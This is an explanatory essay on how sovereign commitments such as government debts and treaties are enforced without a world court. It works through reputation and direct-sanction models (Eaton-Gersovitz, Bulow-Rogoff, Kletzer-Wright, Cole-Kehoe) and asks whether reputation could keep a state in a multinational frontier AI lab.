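# Reputation and Direct Sanctions: How Sovereign Commitments Are Enforced Without a World Court, and Whether Reputation Could Keep a State in a Joint Frontier AI Lab

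## Why would a state keep a promise that no court can enforce?

A sovereign commitment is a promise that no higher authority can force a state to keep. Governments make such promises when they borrow from foreign investors, sign treaties on trade, arms and fishing, or pool money to build scientific facilities that none of them would pay for alone. Many of these promises hold for decades. Economists and political scientists disagree about why, most sharply over government debt, where it is easy to measure what a state gains by breaking its word.

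A company that refuses to repay a loan can be liquidated, but a country cannot. As Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer (2009) explain in *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default*, the company's creditors would sue, and the court would force it to hand over assets, restructure its debts or, in the extreme case, shut down and sell what remained.

### Why ordinary enforcement fails

The oldest obstacle is sovereign immunity, the legal principle that nobody can sue a state in another country's courts unless that state consents. Lawyers derive it from the equality of states, because the courts of one equal should not judge another. Through the nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth, courts treated this immunity as absolute, even in ordinary business between a government and a foreign merchant.

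Sovereign immunity has since shrunk. During the Cold War the United States grew uneasy about granting immunity to Soviet state companies that did business there, and its Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 let private parties sue foreign governments over commercial activity. Britain passed a similar law in 1978. American courts treat issuing bonds as commercial activity, and governments routinely waive any remaining immunity when they sell bonds abroad.

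So a state can now lose a lawsuit, but collecting the money is harder. Few of a state's assets lie in foreign countries, and a government cannot credibly promise to surrender the ones at home. Immunity also remains stronger against seizure than against suit. As Panizza and colleagues describe, the law in the United States and comparable jurisdictions typically shields central bank reserves, and a cautious government can move its money to the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland, which has its own legal protections. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, creditors filed almost 140 lawsuits in New York, Italy and Germany by late 2004, and one of them won a judgment for $725 million. Creditors then tried to seize diplomatic premises, the American accounts of the Argentine postal service and $105 million of central bank reserves in New York, but the courts refused every request.

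Courts sometimes read general waivers of immunity narrowly or ignore them, according to Brookings (2016), and political pressure then has more influence on the outcome. States also have no bankruptcy procedure, so a creditor cannot force a liquidation and a debtor cannot obtain a discharge. An unpaid claim can therefore remain outstanding indefinitely.

Courts can put some pressure on states. Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein (2018), in *Sovereign defaults in court*, counted 158 lawsuits against 34 defaulting states in the United States and Britain between 1976 and 2010, and they argue that the threat of litigation has made default more costly. Argentina paid more than $10 billion in 2016 to creditors who had refused its earlier offers. But Schumacher and colleagues stress that no supranational authority exists to enforce repayment, and their evidence concerns private investors with commercial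 claims under New York or English law. A government usually has no such claim when a treaty partner abandons an agreement. Immunity is also only part of what sets a state apart. Gelpern and Panizza (2022), in *Enough Potential Repudiation*, want economists to give more attention to authority, meaning a state's power to make the rules for its own markets and to bargain with other states over access to theirs.

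The International Court of Justice in The Hague, the principal judicial organ of the United Nations, hears disputes between states. According to its website, it cannot take up a dispute on its own initiative, and the states involved must have accepted its jurisdiction. They can agree to submit a particular dispute, or accept jurisdiction through a clause in a treaty, which more than 300 treaties contain. A state can also declare that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has made the same declaration, and it may attach a time limit or exclude categories of dispute. The United States withdrew its declaration in 1986, and China is among the countries that now have none, according to the Better World Campaign, an American group that promotes support for the United Nations.

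A judgment of the International Court of Justice binds the parties and allows no appeal, but the Court has no means of enforcing it. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, the winning state may turn to the Security Council, which may act "if it deems necessary". The Council has never used this power, according to *A Primer on the Relationship between the Security Council and the International Court of Justice* (Wiheba, 2024). Nicaragua turned to the Council after the Court ruled in its favour against the United States in 1986, but the United States vetoed the draft resolution calling on it to comply. In 2002 Honduras asked the Council to help enforce a 1992 ruling in its border dispute with El Salvador, and the Council made no recommendation.

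Still, Wiheba notes that states comply with most of the Court's decisions. This may overstate their general willingness to comply, because the Court mostly hears disputes that governments were willing to submit, and those are probably the ones they can accept losing. Even so, a state that obeys a ruling it could safely ignore must have some reason other than force.

### Reputation and direct sanctions

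One possible reason is reputation: what others infer from a state's past conduct about how it will act, and how they treat it as a result. If a builder takes deposits and leaves kitchens half finished, people on the street will stop hiring him. They do this to protect their own kitchens, and need not wish him harm.

In a 1997 article in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review*, the economists Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe imagine that the United States signs a fishing treaty with Canada that looks sensible at the time but later proves expensive. Judged on the treaty's costs and benefits alone, the United States should break it. It might still keep the treaty, because a breach would make Canada warier in other dealings that rest on trust, and might make Japan uneasy about an unrelated agreement such as a mutual defence pact.

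The other possible reason is the threat of a direct sanction, a harm that others deliberately impose on a state for breaking or leaving a commitment. A garage uses a direct sanction when it keeps a car until the customer pays the repair bill. In the nineteenth century, creditors' governments sometimes sent troops, but today a sanction is more likely to involve a court order. Elliott Associates, an investment fund that had bought unpaid Panamanian debt at a discount, obtained orders against the American assets of a telephone company that Panama was about to privatize, and another order that would have disrupted a large new bond issue in New York. Panama paid $71 million, close to the full claim. Both the privatization and the bond issue were worth roughly ten times that.

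A loss of reputation is sometimes hard to distinguish from a direct sanction. In an example from Cole and Kehoe, a government defaults on its foreign bankers while negotiating a drilling lease with a foreign oil company, and the company breaks off the talks. Cole and Kehoe treat this as a loss of reputation that has spread from one relationship to another, which is the natural reading if the company has concluded that a government that cheats its bankers will also cheat its drillers. But if the company still expects the government to deal honestly and the lease to be profitable, and withdraws because the bankers or its own government asked it to punish the defaulter, the withdrawal is a direct sanction. Trade credit, the short-term lending that pays for goods in transit, raises the same difficulty. Panizza and colleagues list its denial among direct punishments, although a bank may refuse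 it simply because it fears losing its money.

A company that stays away from a state to protect itself needs no encouragement to keep doing so, but one that stays away to punish the state gives up business it wants. The punishing company is therefore always tempted to relent, and a state that foresees this will discount the threat.

Some economists add that a default can damage the defaulter's own economy, however foreigners respond. Panizza and colleagues find more support for explanations that stress these domestic costs than for those based on outside sanctions or exclusion from international lending. A government deciding whether to pay will consider all of these losses together.

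### When a promise enforces itself

Breaking a promise usually brings a gain now and a loss later, so a state has to weigh present gains against future losses. The discount factor, β, is the value to a state today of one unit received a period later, and it lies between 0 and 1. With periods of a year and β = 0.95, a government treats $100 due next year as worth $95 today. A patient state has a β close to 1. A government that expects to lose office soon may behave as if its β were far lower, even if patience would serve the country better.

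Economists call a promise self-enforcing when the state prefers to keep it with nobody there to compel it. That happens when the present value of what the state would lose by breaking the promise is at least as large as what it would gain. Suppose that breaking it brings a single gain now, called G, and costs the state an amount x in every later period, for ever. The loss one year from now is worth βx today. The loss two years from now is worth β²x, because the state discounts it twice, and so on. The sum of the whole series is

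βx + β²x + β³x + … = βx/(1−β)

and so the state keeps its promise when

βx/(1−β) ≥ G.

Suppose that breaking a promise would gain a government $100 million at once and cost it $10 million in every later year. If the government's discount factor, β, is 0.95, the losses have a present value of $190 million and it keeps its promise. If β is 0.90, they have a present value of $90 million and it breaks the promise. The threshold is β = G/(G + x), where G is the immediate gain and x is the yearly loss, which is about 0.91 here. It is hard to predict what a particular state will do, because a fairly small difference in patience can change its decision and nobody can observe β directly.

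The $190 million loss at β = 0.95 assumes that the other states penalise the offender in every later year. If they forgive the offence after five years, the loss falls to about $43 million, far less than the gain. They would have to keep up the penalty for fifteen years for the loss to exceed the gain. Even if the penalty would be permanent, a government that sees only an even chance of the others reacting at all faces an expected loss of $95 million, which makes breaking the promise slightly the better choice.

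A promise is self-enforcing only if the inequality holds at every date when the state could still abandon it, not just on the day of signing. The state can reconsider in any later year, when G may have grown or x may have shrunk, as with the fishing treaty that became expensive.

Cole and Kehoe's condition for repayment, in the Minneapolis Fed article, has this form. In their model, G is the money a government keeps by cheating its bankers and its hired workers at once, and x is the surplus it forgoes each period because nobody will work for it again. As β approaches 1, the value of that surplus grows without limit, so a patient enough government always pays. It is harder to explain where x comes from. Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff proved in 1989 that losing access to future loans cannot produce this surplus by itself if the defaulter can still invest its savings safely abroad, and much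 of the later literature is a search for other losses that could deter default.

### Leaving and breaking

A borrower can lawfully end a debt only by paying it or settling with its creditors, whereas many international agreements let a member withdraw. Exit means leaving an agreement by the route its terms allow, and breach means breaking it while still bound. If a treaty permits withdrawal on a year's notice, a state that gives notice and pays its dues for that year has exited, while one that gives notice but stops paying the next day is in breach.

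The United States has both withdrawn from a commitment and broken one in its dealings with the International Court of Justice. In 1986 it ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, which it had given voluntarily and could lawfully withdraw. It also did not comply with the Court's 1986 judgment for Nicaragua, breaking the UN Charter's rule that members carry out decisions in cases to which they are parties.

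The difference affects both sides of the inequality for a state thinking of leaving. An orderly exit makes x smaller, because the state did what it had said it might do, so others have less reason to see it as a cheat and weaker grounds for retaliation. A notice period can also make G smaller, since the state must keep meeting its obligations while the others prepare for its absence. Partners may still conclude from a lawful exit, for example, that the state will not stay in any agreement that becomes inconvenient.

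These distinctions matter for the joint frontier AI lab that some people now want governments to create. Several states would own and oversee such a lab, which would build AI systems at the leading edge of capability. Its members would contribute money, computing hardware and researchers, and any of them might one day judge that it could do better alone with what it had learned. No court could order that member to stay, and the agreement might well give it a right to leave. The question is whether the prospect of being distrusted in all its later dealings with other states would be enough to keep it in.

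## Can the fear of losing future loans make a country repay?

During the 1970s banks lent heavily to developing countries, although no court could make those governments pay. The long-term debt that 96 of the countries owed private creditors grew from $32 billion in 1972 to $161 billion in 1978. *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) argues that banks might expect their money back because a country that defaults loses the chance to borrow again, and most countries will need to.

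### Borrowing for bad years

A poor country's income rises and falls with harvests and export prices, but its people need to eat every year. In Eaton and Gersovitz's simplest example, a country borrows when its crops fail and repays when they are plentiful. When repayment is due, the government would rather keep the money, but it repays because its crops may fail again and lenders may refuse to lend to a country that has defaulted. Eaton and Gersovitz assume at first that lenders would never lend to a defaulter again.

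Suppose that a country's income alternates between 120 in a good year and 80 in a bad one, that its discount factor is 0.9, and that banks charge the matching interest rate of about 11 per cent. In each bad year it borrows 18 and spends 98. In the good year that follows it repays 20 and spends 100. Without credit it would spend 120 and 80. An extra unit of spending matters more in a lean year than in a rich one, and economists often allow for this by measuring welfare as the logarithm of spending. A government in a good year, with 20 due, then compares

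repaying: ln 100 + 0.9 × ln 98 ≈ 8.7316

defaulting: ln 120 + 0.9 × ln 80 ≈ 8.7313

and it repays by a hair. Every later pair of years offers the same comparison, so this one settles the matter. If the banks had lent 20 instead of 18, the government would have done better to default. The most they can safely lend is a little over 18, and Eaton and Gersovitz call a limit of this kind a credit ceiling. They note that bankers already set such limits in practice, and that Morgan Guaranty, an American bank, had done so since the late 1960s.

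The ceiling depends on how much the country needs credit. If its income swings only between 110 and 90, no loan is safe, because the country loses too little by facing its bad years alone. Eaton and Gersovitz concluded that a country with an unsteady income can borrow more, so long as the swings are predictable. A country that expects long, steady growth is a worse risk. It wants to borrow now against a richer future, but by the time repayment is due it no longer needs loans. It would repudiate its debts as soon as it had to pay more than it received, so a sensible lender would give it nothing. Raising the interest rate would not help, because a borrower that does not intend to repay does not care what the rate is.

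On this account, a government is most tempted to default in good years, when it owes money and can best do without credit. Most defaults nevertheless happen in bad times. *Sovereign Debt*, a review by Aguiar and Amador (2013), cites a historical study of 169 defaults in which output was on average 1.6 percentage points below trend at the start, although more than a third began with output at or above trend. The theory can fit this record for two reasons. Lenders who foresee the temptation of a good year lend less in the bad year before it, so the temptation mostly results in scarce credit rather than in defaults. And when income is uncertain, as Eaton and Gersovitz recognised, a country can have several bad years in a row, and its debt can fall due while it is still poor.

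A more serious difficulty is that losing access to credit does not seem to hurt a country enough to make it repay. Bolton, Gulati and Panizza (2023), in *Sovereign Debt Puzzles*, report that in models of this type with realistic numbers, reputation alone supports almost no debt, because ups and downs in spending reduce a country's welfare only slightly. Since 2008, modellers have commonly assumed that default also reduces output, to bring the results closer to countries' actual debts. Even then, the models allow too little borrowing, and it is unclear what causes the output loss. Rogoff (2022) wrote that the whole family of models has "limited practical relevance".

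The proof that Rogoff published with Bulow in the 1980s does not depend on how badly a country wants a steady income. It therefore also rules out a possibility that numbers like these leave open, that reputation might do more for a country with unusually large swings in income.

### Saving instead of borrowing

Eaton and Gersovitz had considered whether a defaulter could protect itself by saving. It could hold foreign reserves or build irrigation dams against the next drought. But they expected a defaulter to have trouble investing abroad, because its creditors might confiscate the assets, as banks had done with Iranian balances in late 1979. It might therefore have to hoard gold, which earns no interest.

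The country with incomes of 120 and 80 could instead default in a good year and put 16.2 into a safe foreign bank. At 11 per cent interest the deposit grows to 18 by the next year, so the country again spends 98 in the bad year. In the good year it spends 103.8, compared with 100 if it had repaid. It can do this in every cycle and never borrow again. Because the country earns interest on a deposit but pays interest on a loan, this works for a loan of any size, and the credit ceiling falls from 18 to zero.

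Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published the following year, proved that this holds far more generally. Their model has a country too small to affect the world interest rate and many competing foreign investors willing to accept the market rate of return. The country's income is uncertain, and everyone can see what it earns, invests and pays. Bulow and Rogoff assume only that the country prefers more to less.

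The country may have a "reputation contract" with its lenders. This is an understanding, with no legal force, about how much the country will pay the lenders, or they will pay it, in every possible circumstance. The worst penalty for breaking the understanding is never being offered another.

A defaulter can still buy a cash-in-advance contract, in which it pays an investor first and collects later. The simplest example is a bank deposit. The contract can also work as insurance, with a payout that depends on next year's harvest or the price of copper. Investors will sell such a contract if the expected payout equals the price plus interest and no outcome leaves the country owing anything more. The investor then doesn't need to trust the country, but the country must rely on the investor to pay. Bulow and Rogoff assume that courts in the investor's home country will enforce the contract.

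### When default pays

The argument is easiest to follow when the future is certain. Under any pattern of loans and repayments that rests on trust, a country's debt can never exceed the value of the income it has yet to earn. If its total income has a finite present value, the income earned after a distant date is worth almost nothing today. The debt outstanding at that date, discounted to the present, must therefore also be close to zero, so the discounted debt peaks at some earlier date.

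From the peak onward, the country is a net payer. It may still take new loans, but over any later stretch of years its repayments are worth at least as much, in present value, as the new money it receives.

So the country defaults at the peak. It puts the payments it had promised its lenders into an account abroad, and it draws on that account in years when it would have received a loan under the old arrangement. The account never runs out, because from this date deposits always stay ahead of withdrawals. The country can therefore spend and invest exactly as it would have without defaulting, and it also ends up with extra money worth the full debt it refused to pay.

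Lenders can foresee this, so they will refuse any loan that would take the debt to that peak. But the smaller debts that remain have a peak of their own, where the country would default for the same reason, so lenders must refuse those loans too. This reasoning repeats until no debt is left. Eaton and Gersovitz had thought of the borrower that repudiates once it has to make net payments as a special case, but every country is such a borrower if it can save safely after defaulting.

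When income is uncertain, the date of the peak depends on luck, and Bulow and Rogoff measure debt against future income instead. Let W be the market value of all the country's income from a given year onward, and D the expected present value of the payments it still has to make to its lenders, which is what its debt is worth. Let k be the smallest fraction for which

D ≤ kW

in every possible circumstance. Because k is the smallest such fraction, the debt must in some circumstance come very close to the limit. More exactly, D must at some point be at least k(W − y), where y is the country's income in that year.

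At that point the country stops paying its lenders and starts buying one-year cash-in-advance contracts. Each contract pays out kW − D, reckoned with the values of W and D in the year when it falls due. The payout is never negative, because D never exceeds kW, so investors are willing to sell. In the year of the default the first contract costs the country no more than the payment it was supposed to make. In every later year it puts the payout towards the next contract and adds only P − ky from its own pocket, where P is the payment it would have owed under the old arrangement. (If P − ky is negative, the country takes money out.)

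The country thus keeps all the protection it had before and saves ky in every later year. Any country with that choice would stop honouring the reputation contract, so the contract could be self-enforcing only if k, and therefore the debt, were zero. This is Bulow and Rogoff's Theorem 1, which states that a country's reputation for repayment cannot support any debt on its own.

### An example with an investment project

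Countries also borrow to invest. In their Minneapolis Fed article, Cole and Kehoe apply the theorem to a government with a project to finance. Every second year, the government can invest one unit of money in the project, which returns A units a year later. The government starts with no money but can borrow from competing bankers, who also accept deposits from anyone, regardless of their past behavior. Cole and Kehoe call these bankers Swiss bankers.

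Let A be 1.5 and let the discount factor, β, be 0.9 for bankers and government alike. The bankers then charge 1/β, or 1.11, for each unit they lend. If the government always repays, every harvest leaves it with

1.5 − 1.11 = 0.39.

Suppose that it defaults on the first repayment. It now has the full 1.5 and deposits 0.9 of it. A year later the deposit has grown to 1, which pays for the next round of the project, so the government never has to borrow again. From the default onward every harvest leaves it with

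1.5 − 0.9 = 0.60.

The government gains 0.21 in each cycle forever. The present value of these gains is 1.11, which equals the debt it repudiated.

Greater patience would not make the government more reliable. Patience helps enforce a promise only when breaking it brings a later loss, and here a government that defaults is better off in every later cycle. Repaying costs it 1/β per cycle and saving costs it β, which is less for any β below 1.

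In this example, even a defaulter that had to rely on gold would be better off than if it had repaid. It would set aside 1 from each harvest and keep 0.50, more than the 0.39 left after repayment. The risk of confiscation that worried Eaton and Gersovitz is therefore less of an obstacle than it first appears, provided the government can keep its gold at home and still buy foreign goods with it.

The bankers foresee the default and never make the first loan. A government with no money of its own then cannot start the project, and it loses the 0.39 per cycle that it could have had if it had been able to bind itself to repay. The bankers lose nothing, because competition had already reduced their profit to zero, so the borrower bears the whole cost of being free to default.

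### What lenders can do when they can punish

Countries do borrow, so Bulow and Rogoff asked what else could support the loans. They supposed that lenders could impose a direct sanction that destroyed some of a country's output in every year it remained in default. By their Theorem 2, the debt can never exceed the expected present value of those penalties. If creditors could cost a country $50 million a year for ever, starting next year, and the interest rate was 5 per cent, it could owe at most $1 billion.

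The proof repeats the first one. Bulow and Rogoff show that if the debt exceeded the value of the penalties, the country could default and finance the same spending with cash-in-advance contracts, so the debt cannot exceed that value. A good record of repayment does not raise this limit. The true limit may be lower, since a country can usually bargain with its creditors over what it will pay. *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff's companion paper, studies this bargaining.

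In the 1980s, some people argued that forgiving part of a poor country's debt would harm it, because the country would lose its good reputation with lenders. Bulow and Rogoff replied in *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?* that a reputation for repayment had never been what allowed such a country to borrow, so one that negotiated a reduction would simply gain.

They also pointed to where lenders write their contracts. If repayment depended on reputation, lenders should be as willing to have disputes heard in the borrower's courts as in their own. If it depends on legal rights, they should insist on courts in the creditor countries. International bonds do usually fall under the law of a financial centre such as New York or London. This is decent evidence that lenders value those rights, but weaker evidence that the rights make countries pay, since lenders would want them even if they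 helped only a little.

### What the proof assumes

The conclusion stands or falls with a handful of assumptions, and Bulow and Rogoff defended each of them.

The most important assumption is that a defaulter can save safely abroad. If it cannot keep money in foreign banks or securities, it may have no good substitute for credit, and losing access to loans could hurt it. Bulow and Rogoff reply that a theory that rules out such saving is no longer a pure theory of reputation, in which lenders can only refuse a defaulter new loans. If lenders can also seize its deposits, they have a direct sanction, and the fear of seizure is part of what makes the country pay. Bulow and Rogoff believed that real defaulters did face this threat, and could not simply switch to cash-in-advance contracts because their old creditors would take the assets.

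Aguiar and Amador point out that the proof relies on foreign courts to make banks honour a defaulter's deposits, but an unpaid creditor could ask the same courts to hand those deposits over. Courts refused to let Argentina's creditors seize its central bank reserves, which suggests that a state can shelter at least some of its savings. That makes Theorem 1 more realistic but reduces the penalties that Theorem 2 relies on to explain why anyone lends.

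The assumption of competing lenders matters because a country that defaults needs someone new to deal with. When many investors offer the same service, no single one can hurt the country by refusing it. Bulow and Rogoff accepted that a country might deal more efficiently with lenders who already knew it. Its reputation could then support some debt, but only up to the real cost of moving its business to new institutions. They thought this cost could not be very large relative to the debts of most developing countries, but gave no estimate. Outside banking, too, a state has a reason to protect its standing with a partner that would be hard to replace.

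A defaulter must also be able to insure against the same misfortunes that its lenders had covered. This fails if lenders can see some shocks that nobody can write into an enforceable contract. Bulow and Rogoff doubted that such shocks matter much, because they found it hard to imagine an event that many potential lenders could observe but no contract could describe. Much of what hits a small country also moves prices elsewhere. The country can hedge on world markets against a fall in the price of its exports, and even weather can be similar across several countries. A country that borrows only to even out predictable seasonal swings needs no insurance. They conceded that the available assets might not match every risk exactly, in which case reputation could support a limited amount of debt.

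Governments do not insure themselves as carefully as this argument assumes. Bolton and colleagues note that debt contracts with payments tied to growth, commodity prices or natural disasters hardly exist for sovereign borrowers, although economists have recommended them for decades. They find a political explanation most convincing, because such protection costs money now and pays off in a crisis that may come after the present leaders have left office. Such short-sighted leaders would be poor at carrying out Bulow and Rogoff's plan, which requires a government to default and then reliably save the proceeds. A government that knew it would squander the money might value its access to credit more, but a leader who discounts the future so heavily also has less reason to repay.

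The proof also requires that investors can observe what the country does. If they could not see how much it invested, a default might make them suspect that it had let its economy run down, and they would then charge it more for insurance. Bulow and Rogoff admitted that Theorem 1 does not directly cover this case, but they conjectured that their reasoning would carry over. They argued that a country's leaders seldom know more about the state of the whole economy than its major lenders do. Lenders do not need to know the country's tastes, except that it prefers more to less.

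The last condition is that the country's income has a finite present value. Without it, the country could keep borrowing forever to cover old debts and interest, and its discounted debt might never peak. Bulow and Rogoff mention that their results hold even if this is true only of the world's total income after investment. This is a mild requirement, because it rules out little more than a debt that can outgrow everything the lenders could ever own.

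Some economists defended the older theory by assuming that a country could buy foreign machinery only with new loans, not with its own reserves. Bulow and Rogoff saw no reason why a seller would care where the money came from. They added that if lenders could stop a country from spending its own dollars, the lenders would be interfering with its trade, which is a direct sanction.

Bulow and Rogoff did allow for a reputation that reaches beyond lending. Suppose that a group of countries keep their tariffs low only because each fears a trade war, and that a default on foreign debt would start one. A country in the group might repay its bankers to protect its trade. They applied Theorem 2 to this case and found that the country can borrow up to the amount the trade war would cost it.

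## When can reputation support a promise after all?

Economists who responded to Bulow and Rogoff mostly accepted their proof but questioned its assumptions. They looked for cases where a defaulter cannot save as safely or profitably as the proof requires, or where it loses something that savings cannot replace.

### No safe place to save

In Bulow and Rogoff's model, a country that defaults relies on a foreign court to make banks return its savings. Kletzer and Wright's *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (1998) removes the court. A country with an unsteady income deals with several lenders, and no one can force anyone else to pay. The country and the lenders each hand over money only if they expect to gain from the relationship later.

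Suppose the country whose income alternates between 120 and 80 refuses to pay the 20 it owes its bank. In the next bad year a second bank lends it 18, expecting 20 in the good year that follows. Then the first bank offers to resume its old lending in return for, say, 15. The country can get the same protection against bad years from either bank, so it pays the first bank 15 rather than repay the second bank 20. The second bank can foresee this, so it never makes the loan. Kletzer and Wright call the strategy "cheat the cheater", because the defaulter also cheats any lender that undermines its punishment by lending to it.

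Saving fails for a similar reason. The defaulter is about to go back to its old lender, so a bank holding its deposit has no future business to protect and keeps the money.

Meanwhile the first bank pays the country nothing until the country makes a payment large enough to give the bank the entire gain from starting again. This may take only one period, but it hurts the country as much as never being able to borrow again. The bank has no reason to cancel the punishment, because it profits from the payment. Economists call a punishment renegotiation-proof if the parties would not agree to cancel it when the time came to carry it out. Eaton and Gersovitz's permanent exclusion is not renegotiation-proof, because the country and its lenders would both gain by ending it.

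The country must be patient for any of this to work. Kletzer and Wright give an example in which income typically strays about 4 per cent from its average, as it did in Latin America in the 1980s, and the government is fairly averse to risk. Some lending is possible if the discount factor, β, which measures patience, is above 0.92, and credit can even out the country's spending completely if β is at least 0.96. If welfare is instead measured as the logarithm of spending, which implies a milder dislike of risk, β must be about 0.98 before any lending can start. Few governments that worry about the next election are likely to be that patient.

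Kletzer and Wright's account fits some features of real lending. Governments mostly get short loans that they renegotiate when times are bad, and seldom get insurance, which would depend on the lender's promise to pay later. The account also explains what a loan contract is for when no court will enforce it. The contract shows other lenders who lent first, and therefore whose claims rank ahead of theirs.

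But courts in New York and London do make banks honour their deposits, and a state can shelter much of its money from its creditors. Kletzer and Wright also assume that goods cannot be stored, so the country cannot keep gold at home, although gold was enough to make default worthwhile in the investment example above. Their reply is more convincing when both parties are states, because a government that pays another government in advance has no court to turn to if it gets nothing back.

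### Interest rates no higher than growth

A defaulter that can save safely still needs its savings to earn something. In *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt*, Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2006) keep Bulow and Rogoff's penalty, under which a defaulter may save but never borrow again. But instead of taking the interest rate as given, they let it adjust until the amounts people want to lend and borrow match, in an economy where everyone is free to default.

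In a simple example, two countries' incomes alternate between 120 and 80, and one has its good year when the other has its bad one. Neither economy grows, and the discount factor β is 0.9 for both. If a court could bind them to repay, the interest rate would be about 11 per cent. Without a court, lenders will lend only what a borrower would choose to repay. This limits borrowing, so savers compete for the few safe claims and the rate falls to zero.

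Under Hellwig and Lorenzoni's formula, the two countries can then borrow 14.7 in total, or about 7.4 each if they share it equally. In a good year a country repays 7.4 and lends 7.4, which leaves it 105.3 to spend. In a bad year it collects 7.4 and borrows 7.4, which leaves it 94.7. If it defaults in a good year, it keeps the 7.4 it owed, but it can no longer borrow in the bad year, so it must save that money along with the 7.4 it would have lent. It still spends 105.3 in the good year and 94.7 in the bad year, so it gains nothing by defaulting.

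At a positive interest rate, the country would have gained by defaulting, like the defaulter that saved at 11 per cent. In a growing economy, the interest rate would have to exceed the growth rate for default to bring a gain. Hellwig and Lorenzoni prove more generally that a debt limit is self-enforcing exactly when a borrower at the limit could always repay its old debt by borrowing up to the next limit. Such a debt never has to shrink relative to what the borrower can owe, so the peak at which Bulow and Rogoff's country defaults may never arrive.

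Bulow and Rogoff excluded this case by assuming that future income has a finite present value. This seemingly mild assumption fails when the interest rate never exceeds the growth rate, because the present value of each year's income then does not shrink as the year gets more distant. Hellwig and Lorenzoni call the assumption unwarranted because it rules out the debts that arise in their model.

They show that this kind of debt behaves like unbacked paper money, which people accept only because they expect others to accept it later. This makes the result fragile, since the same economy has another equilibrium (a set of mutually consistent expectations and choices) in which nobody lends. A period of low interest rates is not enough to sustain such debt, because borrowers' debt limits must keep pace with interest permanently. A small country that cannot influence the world interest rate cannot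 create these conditions. The argument is also of little help with treaties, which involve no loan to roll over.

### A second relationship at stake

Bulow and Rogoff considered a government that loses only its lenders when it defaults. But a government also needs workers, suppliers and allies, and some of them may react to a default too. When misconduct in one relationship changes how others treat the state in another, the effect is called a reputation spillover. *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships With Enduring and Transient Benefits* (Cole and Kehoe, 1994) works out when such a spillover can support a debt. Cole and Kehoe simplified the model in a later Minneapolis Fed article.

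They start from the government with an investment project and the Swiss bankers who accept anyone's savings. The government also runs a second project, for which it hires N workers in every period. Each worker produces A units and could earn ω elsewhere, so the government promises a wage of ω. It pays only after the work is done, so the workers have to trust it. Suppose that if the government ever breaks its word to either group, the bankers never lend to it again and the workers never work for it again.

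A government that is going to lose everyone's trust might as well cheat everyone at once. It keeps the loan repayment, ρ, which equals 1/β on a loan of one unit, and the wage bill, ωN. From the next period on it goes without the workers' surplus, (A − ω)N. It therefore honours both promises if

ρ + ωN ≤ β(A − ω)N/(1 − β).

The right-hand side is the discounted value of losing the workers' surplus in every later period. Suppose A = 1.5, ω = N = 1, and β = 0.9. The government could gain 2.11 by cheating (1.11 from the bankers and 1 from the workers), but it would lose 4.5. It therefore pays everyone, and the bankers can safely lend the full unit.

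At β = 0.8 it would gain 2.25 by cheating on the full loan and lose only 2.0, so it would cheat. The bankers can still make a smaller loan. The workers' surplus is worth 2.0, and 1.0 of that is needed to deter it from cheating the workers, which leaves 1.0 to secure the loan. With interest at 25 per cent, a repayment of 1.0 allows a loan of 0.8. The full loan becomes possible when β reaches about 0.82.

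The size of the second relationship also matters. With two workers instead of one, a government with β = 0.8 would gain 3.25 by cheating and lose 4.0, so it could have the full loan. But even a large relationship does little to deter cheating if the government barely profits from it. If β is 0.9 again and the single worker could earn 1.3 elsewhere, the project still employs one person and produces 1.5, but the government would lose only 0.2 a period without it, or 1.8 in all. That is less than the 2.41 it could gain by cheating, so the safe loan falls to 0.45.

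### Why the benefits must last

The workers can deter a default because the government will always need them. Cole and Kehoe call this a relationship with enduring benefits, meaning that the value of staying on good terms never runs out. In a relationship with transient benefits, that value falls to zero in finite time. Borrowing from the Swiss bankers has only transient benefits, because the government stops needing them once it has received its largest loan.

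A second transient relationship does not help. If the government borrows from two groups of bankers who both shut it out after any default, both the gain and the loss from cheating double, so its choice stays the same.

The same problem arises outside debt, as when two countries share an oil field. Each can pump slowly, at one barrel per period, or fast, at two. If either pumps fast, they recover only a fraction of each barrel pumped, say 0.9, and the rest is lost. Over the life of the field, patient countries do best if both pump slowly.

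When two barrels remain, each country gets one if both pump slowly. A country that pumps fast while the other pumps slowly takes two-thirds and recovers 1.2 barrels. Pumping fast is also better if the other country does the same, since it yields 0.9 barrels rather than 0.6. Both therefore pump fast at the end, whatever happened before. In the period before that, neither has any later cooperation to protect, so both pump fast then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first day.

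Suppose that bankers and the other oil country now both stop cooperating with a government that breaks a promise to either. The government still has nothing to lose when the last oil comes up, so it will not repay a loan due then. Bankers therefore refuse that loan, which leaves the government no reason to keep its promises in the period before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so cooperation fails in both relationships.

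Cole and Kehoe say it is easy to construct similar examples in which states build a single space station or protect a given stock of intellectual property. Once the station is finished, or the protected knowledge has lost all its value, the partners have nothing left to withhold from one another. If they had to supply the station together every year, they could still withhold supplies for as long as the station needed them. Cole and Kehoe add in their Minneapolis Fed article that whether the oil field itself is transient depends on the details of the technology.

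The rule has exceptions. Cole and Kehoe mention a 1990 result by the economist Glenn Loury, who showed that countries sharing two separate oil stocks can cooperate even though both stocks will run out. Partners can also deter misconduct in some relationships that end on a known date. This works if they have a good and a bad way of dealing with each other in the final period, each stable once everyone expects it, so that they can threaten to settle on the bad one. Cole and Kehoe thought such cases a poor match for the relationships that Bulow and Rogoff had in mind.

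Even with an enduring relationship, spillover is only one possible outcome. In another equilibrium, the workers keep working as long as the government pays them, whether or not it repays its bankers. The government then pays its workers but would default on any loan, so no banker lends. The condition above shows when spillover could support a debt if people expected it, but gives no reason for them to expect it.

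### What a default reveals

Such a reason exists if people are unsure what sort of government they face. In the second half of their 1994 paper, Cole and Kehoe add a small chance that the government is honest, meaning that it never breaks a contract because doing so would trouble it too much. An ordinary government weighs gains and losses as before. Nobody can tell which kind they face until the government breaks a promise, which reveals that it is ordinary. When a government defaults on a loan, its workers therefore learn that it could break its promises to them too, and they leave to protect themselves.

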